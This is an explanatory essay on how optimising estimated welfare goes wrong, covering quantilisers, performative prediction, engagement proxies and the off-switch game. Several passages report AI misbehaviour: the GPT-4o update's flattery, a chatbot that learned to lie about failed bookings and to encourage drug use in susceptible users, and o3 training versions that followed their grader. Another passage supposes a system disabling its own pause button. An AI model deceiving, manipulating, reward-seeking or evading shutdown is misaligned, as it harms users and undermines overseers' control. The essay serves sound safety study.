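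Another approach is to penalise rules for departing from past practice, where there is plenty of data. The usual measure of departure is the KL divergence,

D = Σ P(a) · ln(P(a) / Q(a)),

where P(a) and Q(a) are the probabilities of action a under the new rule and under past practice. Developers use the same penalty when they train chatbots on human feedback. It protects against many small errors but, as Kwa and colleagues prove, not against heavy-tailed ones. Suppose a data error makes one odd action appear to raise a person's income by €10 million. Past practice took that action once in a million cases, and the new rule takes it once in a thousand. The average estimated gain is then about €10,000 per person, while D is only 0.006. (Turning a coin toss into a certainty scores 0.69.) A measure with a ceiling, such as life satisfaction from 0 to 10, rules out an error of this size. Kwa and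 colleagues also found that the scores of two open reward models mostly looked light-tailed, so the danger may be greater for estimates of income than for today's chatbot training. Staying close to past practice also gives up the most where past practice was worst.

*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) takes the later test into account when choosing a rule. It rates each rule by its expected gain and its expected z-score, the estimated gain on held-out data divided by its standard error. The rule with the highest expected z-score makes a small change whose benefit the agency can confirm with the data. Raising the expected gain further lowers the chance of passing the test, so the agency has to decide how much of that chance to give up for a larger gain. These rules give each person a probability of getting each action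 instead of a fixed action, which suits an agency that wants to keep learning but may be hard to explain to the people affected.

Quantilisers, which the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limit how hard a system optimises. A quantiliser starts from a trusted way of choosing, such as what a caseworker might do, and picks at random from the top fraction q of those choices by estimated value. No action is more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted method. Suppose the trusted method is equally likely to choose any of 100 programmes, and one would cause serious harm that the estimates miss. A quantiliser with q = 10% chooses that programme at most 10% of the time, while a maximiser might choose it every time.

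In the example without blunders, picking at random from the top ten programmes gives an expected true effect of about 0.04 SD, compared with 0.056 for picking the top one. If one evaluation in 100 contains a blunder, both methods give about 0.04. With 1,000 programmes, the quantiliser's expected effect is still about 0.04, while the maximiser's is less than 0.01. But the quantiliser's guarantee depends on how often the behaviour it starts from does harm. If caseworkers already do harm in 5% of cases, a quantiliser with q = 10% could do harm in half of all cases.

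### When another experiment is worth its price

These remedies all use existing evidence, but an agency can also pay for more. More evidence has value only if it might change the decision. Suppose a programme costs £700 per person, and a one-point gain in life satisfaction for a year is worth about £16,000. If the agency is sure that the effect is between 0.05 and 0.10 points for a year, the benefit is at least £800 per person, so the agency should run the programme without paying for a trial first.

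Suppose the effect is equally likely to be 0.10 points, worth £1,600, or zero. The programme's expected net gain is £100 per person, so without a trial the service should run it. If the service could learn the true effect first, it would gain £900 half the time and nothing otherwise, or £450 on average. Perfect information is therefore worth £350 for each person who might later get the programme, and no trial can be worth more than that.

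A real trial with 1,000 people in each arm has a standard error of about 0.09 points. The service does best to run the programme if the estimate is above about 0.03 points, where the expected costs and benefits balance. It will then adopt the programme 78% of the time if it works and 37% of the time if it doesn't. The expected gain is

0.5 × 0.78 × £900 − 0.5 × 0.37 × £700 ≈ £220,

or £120 more per person than without a trial. If the service insists on a statistically significant result, it will adopt a working programme only 20% of the time, and its expected gain falls to about £80. The same trial then leaves it worse off than if it had never run one.

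The £120 has to be compared with the full cost of the trial. If surveys and staff cost £200,000, and 5,000 people go without the programme while the service waits for the result, at an expected loss of £100 each, the total cost is £700,000. At £120 per person, the trial is worth running if about 6,000 or more people might get the programme afterwards.

An action that costs little needs less evidence to justify it. Bansak and colleagues estimate that the Swiss placement tool costs 50 francs per adult to run and that an extra month's work benefits public finances by 1,950 francs. Less than one extra day of work per adult covers the cost, and the trial found a gain of 0.7 months over three years. To justify using the tool, officials needed to know that it wasn't making refugees' prospects worse, but not whether the gain was 10% or 73%.

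## When acting on the estimates changes people and data

The winner's curse comes from errors already in the estimates before anyone acts on them. Acting on the estimates can also create new errors, because it changes the people the system makes predictions about and the records it learns from.

### Caseworkers and a risk score

Suppose an employment service's model gives 1,000 similar jobseekers a 60% risk of being out of work in a year, and this is exactly their risk without help. Caseworkers offer intensive counselling to anyone with a score above 50%, and counselling cuts the risk to 40%. A year later, 400 of the 1,000 are out of work instead of the predicted 600. Counselling caused the whole difference, but the result makes the score look far too high.

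If the service retrains the model on these records, the score falls to 40%. Caseworkers then stop offering counselling to such people, and 600 of the next 1,000 are out of work a year later. A second retraining returns the score to 60%. The cycle then repeats, and each model fits the latest data but mispredicts outcomes for the next group.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. They write D(θ) for the data that result from using a model with parameters θ, and judge the model by its performative risk,

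PR(θ) = E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where Z is a person's features and outcome. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D is the same whichever model is in use. When it isn't, a model can reduce its error either by fitting people better or by making them easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also called *Performative Prediction*, call these learning and steering.

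Predictions can stabilize over repeated retraining if outcomes respond smoothly and mildly to them. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges people more interest when it expects them to default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose (with invented numbers) that risky borrowers default 70% of the time on ordinary terms, and that every 10 points of predicted risk above 50% adds 2 points to the true risk. If the bank predicts 70%, 74% default. After retraining, it predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. With further retraining, the predictions approach 75%, where they match outcomes.

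Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it. The bank could never tell from its records that its interest rates had caused some of the defaults.

A stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate. If the bank predicted 83%, about 77% of these borrowers would default. The average squared error would still fall from 0.188 to 0.183, because the outcome would be closer to certain. Optimising a model purely for accuracy can therefore favour predictions that harm people.

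The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts undermine themselves in this way. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a model can always make predictions that are right on average about the outcomes they cause, if the predictions can be partly random. In the jobseeker example, the model would give each person a score very close to 50%, randomly just above or just below the threshold. Half would get counselling, and 500 would be out of work, as predicted. The original score of 60% always looks wrong, but it left only 400 out of work.

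The service could avoid this problem by still predicting what would happen *without* help and separately measuring the effect of using the score. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) shows that, under certain assumptions, retraining leaves such a baseline prediction roughly unchanged. The size of the problem also depends on whether anyone acts on the predictions. In a pilot that Liu and colleagues describe, caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers.

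### When a proxy stops tracking welfare

A system also needs a goal it can measure. A social media company may want to keep its users entertained, but that goal is too vague to determine which post to show someone next, as *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out. Companies therefore use a proxy, such as clicks or time spent.

A proxy can track welfare well in old records and stop doing so once a system optimises it. Suppose a chatbot company finds that its most helpful conversations tend to be its longest, and trains the chatbot to make conversations longer. Solving another of the user's problems adds two minutes, while ending every reply with a teasing question adds five. Training therefore favours the teasing questions, and length stops tracking helpfulness. Length tracked helpfulness in the old records because they contained no teasing questions,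 so collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't have revealed the problem.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats performative prediction as broader than that law, because the concept covers the whole cycle in which developers optimise a model, release it and thereby change the data.

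In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited a proxy in use at Twitter, which in February 2023 ranked tweets by how likely a user was to reply, retweet, linger and so on. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets this algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked the users questions about all of these tweets.

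The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24 SD), and they made readers feel worse about their opponents (0.17 SD). Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. But when the researchers asked users whether they wanted to see such tweets, users rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 SD higher overall, and its political choices 0.18 SD lower.

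The audit measured reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may not last. An experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of their ranking algorithms on political hostility over periods of up to three months. When Milli and colleagues changed the proxy and re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but mainly because tweets from the other political side disappeared. Hostility *towards* that side stayed about the same.

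In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found signs of a feedback loop on the same site, by then called X. They studied 715 Americans in autumn 2024. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their stated values (a correlation of 0.30), but what the algorithm promoted tended to go against those values (−0.15). People's likes and reposts mostly fitted their values, while their replies fitted much less well. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so people who argue with posts they object to may be shown more of them. The researchers haven't tested this explanation experimentally, and only 149 participants supplied usable data on their likes, reposts and replies.

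### The flattering update to GPT-4o

User ratings are also a proxy for welfare. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update four days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not quantify the ratings' contribution.

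The model had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery and went by the users' response. That response couldn't reveal the problem because, like the new reward, it largely measured whether people liked the replies at the time. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

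### Raising the score by changing the person

Even a system that optimises what people report about their lives as a whole can raise those reports by choosing when to ask or by changing the people who answer. An app could ask about life satisfaction just after good news. It could persuade a jobseeker who hoped for skilled work to expect nothing better than odd shifts, so that they rate the same life 7 instead of 5. A randomised trial would count the two extra points as a benefit. The app could also change what people want until they want whatever it can easily provide.

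Forbidding all influence on people's expectations and wants would go too far, since good therapists and teachers change them too. But when a person's judgement before the change differs from their judgement after it, it is hard to decide which should count.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. He rates the first one he is shown −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who would be grateful for the change and rates each later one +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead, even though the original Bob would be appalled.

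They compare eight objectives that such a system could have, and find a flaw in each:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | The system holds people to wishes they have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the system | It can't help people to improve their outlook, and may still influence them badly |
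| The person at each moment, with no influence on their views allowed | There may be little the system can do |
| The person right now, ignoring the future | The system is less capable and may still choose clickbait |
| One version of the person chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version of the person, who must all find the system at least as good as inaction | Inaction may be the only option left |

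Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A system that looks one step ahead won't convert Bob, but it will show people clickbait because it ignores the later loss of trust. A system that plans further ahead takes that loss into account, but it can also gain from manipulating people slowly. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having settled the question.

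### Learning whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get good ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot's tool for booking travel returned an error that users couldn't see. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

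In a therapy setting, the researchers then had only 2% of the simulated users reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The chatbot learned to identify these susceptible users from their background descriptions and encourage the behaviour, while giving everyone else sound advice. The descriptions hinted that susceptible users were gullible, but the chatbot also learned to target them without those hints. Harm to so few people could easily be hidden in an average effect, like the harm that training did to the long-term unemployed in the first example.

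The researchers tried two obvious remedies, and neither worked well. Adding safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm, though it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk people out of travelling instead. The users were simulated, so these experiments show what training can do if some users reward harm, but not how many real people would reward it.

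Developers might prefer to have a model, such as a learned welfare function, grade the system, but a system can learn to seek high scores from a model too. This is hard to detect, because seeking a high score and trying to do the task well lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the right thing. To separate the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained copies of a model on invented documents about what its grader would reward and what its users or developers wanted. The documents for one copy reversed the preferences in the documents for the other, so the researchers could see whether the model's behaviour followed the supposed preferences of the grader or those of the users or developers.

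*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and found that they often followed the grader. These versions aren't the o3 that OpenAI released, and the study didn't concern welfare. But a system trained to score well on a welfare function could go wrong in the same way, and its developers wouldn't notice the problem in cases where the function's scores were correct.

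### Safeguards and their gaps

The most useful safeguard is a permanent holdout group, people whom the operator randomly leaves outside the system's influence. If the employment service holds out 500 of its 10,000 jobseekers, their records show what happens without the system. The service needs this information to retrain its risk score and to measure the system's effect. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, comparing the holdout group with the other 9,500 jobseekers can reliably detect an average difference of about 0.26 points. Pooling four yearly intakes of that size would lower this to 0.13 points. The comparison would miss smaller effects and serious harm to a few people. The service also has to justify withholding a system that may help the people in the holdout group.

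The system may also influence the holdout group indirectly. Twitter's algorithm affects what people post and whom they follow, so it had partly shaped even the unranked tweets in Milli and colleagues' comparison. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of editors who write more sensational headlines because a news recommender rewards clicks. Readers who never use the recommender see those headlines too. Holding out whole towns would capture some of these effects but cost much more.

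Someone other than the system's operator should measure the outcomes. An outside body can survey people and also ask about facts that persuasion is less likely to distort, such as earnings or how often they saw friends. Keeping the questions and dates hidden from the system prevents it from coaching people on their answers or timing its actions to the survey. The survey can still miss harm when people have lowered their expectations, because someone who has given up on skilled work may honestly report being satisfied. If developers train the system on the results, the survey also becomes another proxy for welfare.

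Delayed measures catch harms that people discover later, such as a booking that never existed, and hindsight feedback applies this idea to training. But some people drop out before the later survey, and the system may have changed many times by then. A system trained to optimise the later answers also has more time to influence the people who give them, so delayed surveys are safer for checking a system than for training it.

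Developers can also limit how the system may influence people. They could forbid it from mentioning the survey, using signs of loneliness or dependence when choosing a reply, or talking people out of their goals unless they ask for help with that. Such rules block only the methods that developers have thought of, and the system may find others, as the booking chatbot did once lying was no longer rewarded.

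The operator should decide before launch which signs will make it stop the deployment. One is a rise in the system's own welfare score while results from the outside survey stay flat. Others are clear harm to any group named in advance and unease among expert testers. OpenAI has committed to blocking launches over such testers' concerns even when user trials look good. Watching many groups will produce false alarms, so the operator might pause and investigate before withdrawing the system permanently.

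Investigators will need to know what changed and when. Lambert and colleagues propose a Reward Report, which records what a system optimises, whom it may affect and every later change. Not every model needs this much attention. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) suggests sorting models by how strongly their predictions change outcomes and how serious those changes are. A risk score that caseworkers ignore would rank low, and a chatbot that advises millions of people about their lives would rank high.

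Stopping a deployment doesn't undo its effects. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, but that didn't reverse what people had already done on the newer version's advice. An employment service could go back to an old model just as quickly, but a jobseeker who had stopped applying for skilled work might not start again.

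## How much authority to give the estimates

Some effects of a deployment can't be reversed, so an agency has to decide in advance how far a system may act on its estimates. The system could inform a human decision, warn of harmful actions or veto them, rank options within limits that people have set, or act alone to maximise estimated welfare. Its authority can vary by decision. An employment service might let its software choose when to send reminders but not whose support to cut.

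### Four levels of authority

At the lowest level of authority, a caseworker sees each programme's estimated effect and decides. The estimates can be rough if they are calibrated, meaning that the stated ranges contain the results about as often as they should. A caseworker who knows that a jobseeker looks after a sick parent can correct an estimate that doesn't account for this. Caseworkers who approve whatever they see won't make such corrections. In the Swiss refugee trial, placement officers followed nearly all the recommendations, even though many were random draws. If staff almost never overrule the system, the system is in effect making the decisions and needs the evidence required for a higher level.

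If a system has a veto, the service needs to know how many harmful actions it misses and how many harmless ones it blocks. The system doesn't have to distinguish a good programme from a slightly better one. Suppose 100 of 10,000 planned referrals would do serious harm, and the system blocks 90 of them along with 5% of the rest. About 85% of its blocks are then mistakes, because it stops 495 harmless referrals. If each of those would have raised life satisfaction by 0.15 points for a year, the mistakes lose 74 WELLBYs. The veto is worth having only if the 90 harmful referrals would each have lowered life satisfaction by more than about 0.8 points for a year, slightly more than the average drop that goes with losing a job. Mistakes do less damage if the system only issues warnings that caseworkers can override. Overrides also produce some evidence about whether the warnings are right, though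 it will be biased because caseworkers will tend to let the safer referrals through.

When the system ranks options, one decision rule may cover thousands of people. The service then needs to measure the programmes' effects on its own jobseekers, preferably in a trial, and evaluate the rule on data that wasn't used to learn it. It can tolerate wrong choices between programmes of nearly equal value, but not an error that favours one programme for a whole group.

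A system that acts alone would also design programmes and set its own limits. Its operator would need evidence that the welfare measure still tracks welfare when the system optimises for it, that the system's forecasts hold for untried actions, and that effects on other people or in later years don't cancel the gains. No study has yet provided this evidence for open-ended action.

| Level | What the employment system does | Evidence it needs | Errors the service can accept |
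|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Shows caseworkers the estimated effect of each programme | Calibrated ranges | Wrong estimates that caseworkers can catch |
| Warn or veto | Stops referrals likely to do serious harm | Rates of missed harms and false alarms | Some harmless referrals delayed |
| Rank within limits | Assigns training, cash or counselling within a budget | A local trial, a separate test of the rule and a holdout group | Mix-ups between nearly equal programmes |
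| Act alone | Invents programmes and decides whom to help | All of the above for each new kind of action, plus long-run outcomes measured by outsiders | Small, reversible ones |

### Aiming at wellbeing directly

The wellbeing function in the AI Safety Book would score every action, which suits the highest level. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) also want systems to promote good lives as well as prevent harm. The group, which includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that a system can obey every rule and still erode people's independence or trust in one another. But they oppose maximising a single score such as happiness, partly because a good life may include struggle and moral conflict.

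Such a system could become paternalistic, pushing people towards someone else's idea of a good life. Laukkonen and colleagues answer that people should choose the goals themselves. A jobseeker who asks an assistant to hold them to ten applications a week has agreed to be reminded. This answer works better for a personal assistant than for a public service, which needs some common measure to divide a limited number of places among people who want different things.

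AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) raises a different objection. If AIs are sentient and get more pleasure from the same resources than people do, maximising total wellbeing could mean favouring them over people, or even replacing people. The essay is a polemic, but it accepts that some of the AI company employees it criticises would reject that conclusion. An employment service could avoid the problem by counting only human welfare, but someone still has to decide whose welfare counts. The essay is more convincing when it argues that a small group of employees shouldn't make such decisions for a public that doesn't share their views.

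### Asking before acting

The computer scientist Stuart Russell would have systems stay uncertain about what people want and defer to them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper Russell co-wrote, show why uncertainty can make deference worthwhile. A system can act at once, propose the action and wait for an answer, or switch itself off. The action is worth U to the person, but the system doesn't know U. Switching off is worth zero. If the person approves the action exactly when U is positive, waiting beats the better of the other two options by

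min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) },

which is never negative.

Suppose a course has a 70% chance of raising a jobseeker's life satisfaction by 0.2 points and a 30% chance of lowering it by 0.3 points. Enrolling them without asking yields an average gain of 0.14 − 0.09 = 0.05 points. Asking first yields 0.14 points if the jobseeker knows which case applies, because they will refuse the course when it would make them worse off.

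People also make mistakes. If the jobseeker answers wrongly more than 39% of the time, enrolling them without asking works better than asking. If the system is 95% sure the course is good, that threshold falls to 7%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise makes deference depend on the system's confidence in its own decision and in the human's.

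This is a serious weakness, because a wrongly confident system will stop consulting people just when they most need to overrule it. An agency that wants its system to defer should make deference a fixed rule, at least for decisions that are hard to reverse.

The original game also assumes that the person knows what the action is worth. A jobseeker knows whether they want office work, but not whether the course leads to it. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study cases where each side knows something the other doesn't. In one example, a person knows whether their computer runs an old or a new operating system, and an assistant knows which of the two its file-deleting code fits. The four combinations are equally likely:

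| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old computer | +3 | −5 |
| New computer | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, without saying which code it has, the best average result is 1. If it runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. So even a perfectly helpful assistant with a rational user sometimes does better by not asking. If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user could make every decision and the average would be 2.

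The employment service should therefore show jobseekers its estimates before asking what they want. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or allowing limited communication, can make the best assistant defer less.

### Preserving people's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, would have a system keep many possible goals within people's reach, without learning which goals they actually have. With the settings in their experiment, a person's power in bits is

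W = log₂ Σ V(g)²,

where V(g) is the person's chance of achieving goal g if they pursue it. Someone who could be sure of getting any of four jobs has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If each job were only a 50% chance, the sum would be 4 × 0.25 = 1 and the person would have no power by this measure.

This way of adding up power across people protects those who have least. In its simplest form, each person contributes −2^(−W) to the total, where W is their power in bits. Taking away someone's last choice between two options lowers their power from one bit to zero, which lowers the total by 0.5. Giving more power to another person who already has one bit can't make up for that, because it always raises the total by less than 0.5.

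In a small simulated world, a robot trained on this objective fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the human's way in all five training runs. It had no information about where the human wanted to go.

This approach avoids predicting welfare, but it still requires predicting consequences, because V(g) is a probability that depends on what the system does. To tell whether a computer course widens a jobseeker's options, the service has to estimate how the course would change their chance of getting each kind of job. Someone also has to list the goals, and ten nearly identical office jobs could count as ten options. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the system might sometimes mislead people about one another, or disable its own pause button if its model implies that the system is very helpful.

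Giving one person more power can take it from others. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one user in 400 randomly generated grid worlds that also contained a bystander. They measured power by how much a person's actions influence what happens next. The trained assistants left the bystander with less power than a randomly acting assistant did in 27% to 96% of worlds, depending on the trained assistant's abilities and objective. The 96% came from an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander in place. In another world, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them didn't help the user.

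These are toy worlds, so the percentages don't show how often real assistants would do this. Still, the French job-search programme seems to have had much the same effect, helping some jobseekers but leaving others worse off. Heitzig and Potham's objective counts everyone, which should reduce the problem, but the system then needs a model of everyone it affects. When Yang and colleagues counted both people's power equally, this often restored the bystander's power, but the user reached fewer goals.

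### Limiting the harm to any person or group

Another approach is to maximise total welfare without letting anyone fall below a minimum. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, write the problem as

maximise Σ wₙUₙ, subject to Uₙ ≥ bₙ for every person n,

where wₙ is the person's weight and bₙ is their floor. Uₙ measures how well the system's choices fit the person's preferences, compared with choosing at random. They prove that the solution is the same as maximising an ordinary weighted total, with extra weight for people who would otherwise fall below their floors.

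They tested this on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot replies. Maximising the total and standard training on human feedback both left some people worse off than random choices would have. The floors limited those losses, but the average fell as the floors rose, mostly because of the few people who needed protection.

In the first invented employment example, a rule that no group's life satisfaction may fall would forbid training everyone, because training harms the long-term unemployed.

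Floors are harder to enforce for effects on people's lives than for preferences. A service can't observe a programme's effect on each individual, so it can check floors only for groups, and group estimates contain sampling error. Suppose the service divides 10,000 jobseekers into 20 equal groups and randomly gives half of each group a programme that raises everyone's life satisfaction by 0.10 points. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, about six of the 20 groups will appear harmed. The service therefore has to decide how likely harm must be before it withdraws a programme from a group. Withdrawing it after every negative estimate would deny some groups a programme that helps them, but waiting for near-certainty would leave others in a programme that harms them.

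### Whether consequences are too hard to foresee

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) doubts that alignment can rest on consequences at all. Judging actions by their results requires an accurate model of the world, which Großmann considers infeasible in an open society. Small changes can have large effects. For example, an AI's explanations of unfamiliar software might each be harmless alone but enable an attack that a hacking group would otherwise have abandoned. Systems also change what they measure. Police sent to an area record more crime there, and a model trained on those records may send even more police. It is also unclear how far ahead to judge consequences, since an AI that invented a useful technology in 2000 might look harmful decades later. Much of this, unlike the cluelessness problem, concerns effects that people may live to see.

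The objection is strong against a system that acts alone across society, but much weaker against one that chooses among three programmes whose average effects the service has measured. Großmann's examples show that a model can miss important effects, but not that every estimate is too poor to use.

Decisions made without estimates also have consequences. Offering courses to whoever has waited longest affects who finds work, and so does leaving every decision to caseworkers. In one set of Swiss estimates, the programmes caseworkers used most seemed to do harm. Großmann's own proposals include assessing the likely effects of AI on society and monitoring the actual ones, which also requires estimates.

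This reply doesn't justify having the system maximise the estimates case by case. An agency can instead use them to choose a simple rule, then make the system follow it. A stable rule gives up some gains for unusual people, but it is easier to test and gives the system fewer chances to exploit an error.

### Consent and responsibility

Someone has to choose the welfare measure, the weights and the floors. Laukkonen and colleagues ask whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to do so, and describe early attempts to involve the public. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked a demographically representative group of about 1,000 people to help write principles for a language model. The model trained on those principles showed less bias and did equally well on standard benchmarks. OpenAI surveyed more than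 1,000 people worldwide and changed some of its rules for model behaviour, but it kept the final say and rejected some of the proposals.

A public employment service could go further by letting an elected body set the price of a point of life satisfaction and the floors for each group. It should also consult jobseekers, who know what unemployment is like.

Jobseekers should be able to refuse a recommendation without losing their benefits, because otherwise their agreement means little. Refusals can also improve decisions, as households' own choices did in the Japanese electricity trial. But people outside the programme, such as a jobseeker who loses a vacancy to someone with an AI coach, can't refuse its effects on them. Limits on harm to outsiders therefore have to come from a body that is accountable to them as well as to participants.

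When an estimate proves wrong, Großmann thinks the people and institutions that deployed the system should remain accountable. Laukkonen and colleagues describe two models for AI agents. One holds developers or owners strictly liable for what an agent does, and the other treats the agent as a legal person that might own resources to meet its obligations. The second model would not suit a public service well, because officials could blame the software for a decision they had authorised.

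Großmann points out that negligence law judges an action by what was knowable at the time. By that standard, officials aren't at fault if they relied on a sound trial and got an unlucky result, but they might be if they skipped the trial. To tell these cases apart, the service has to record each estimate, its margin of error, the evidence behind it and who approved its use.

A fault-based standard still leaves many people without a remedy. A jobseeker can seldom prove that a course harmed them, because the evidence usually covers only the effect on a group. If later evidence shows that a course harmed the long-term unemployed on average, the service should offer everyone in that group another programme or compensation, without asking each of them to prove a loss.
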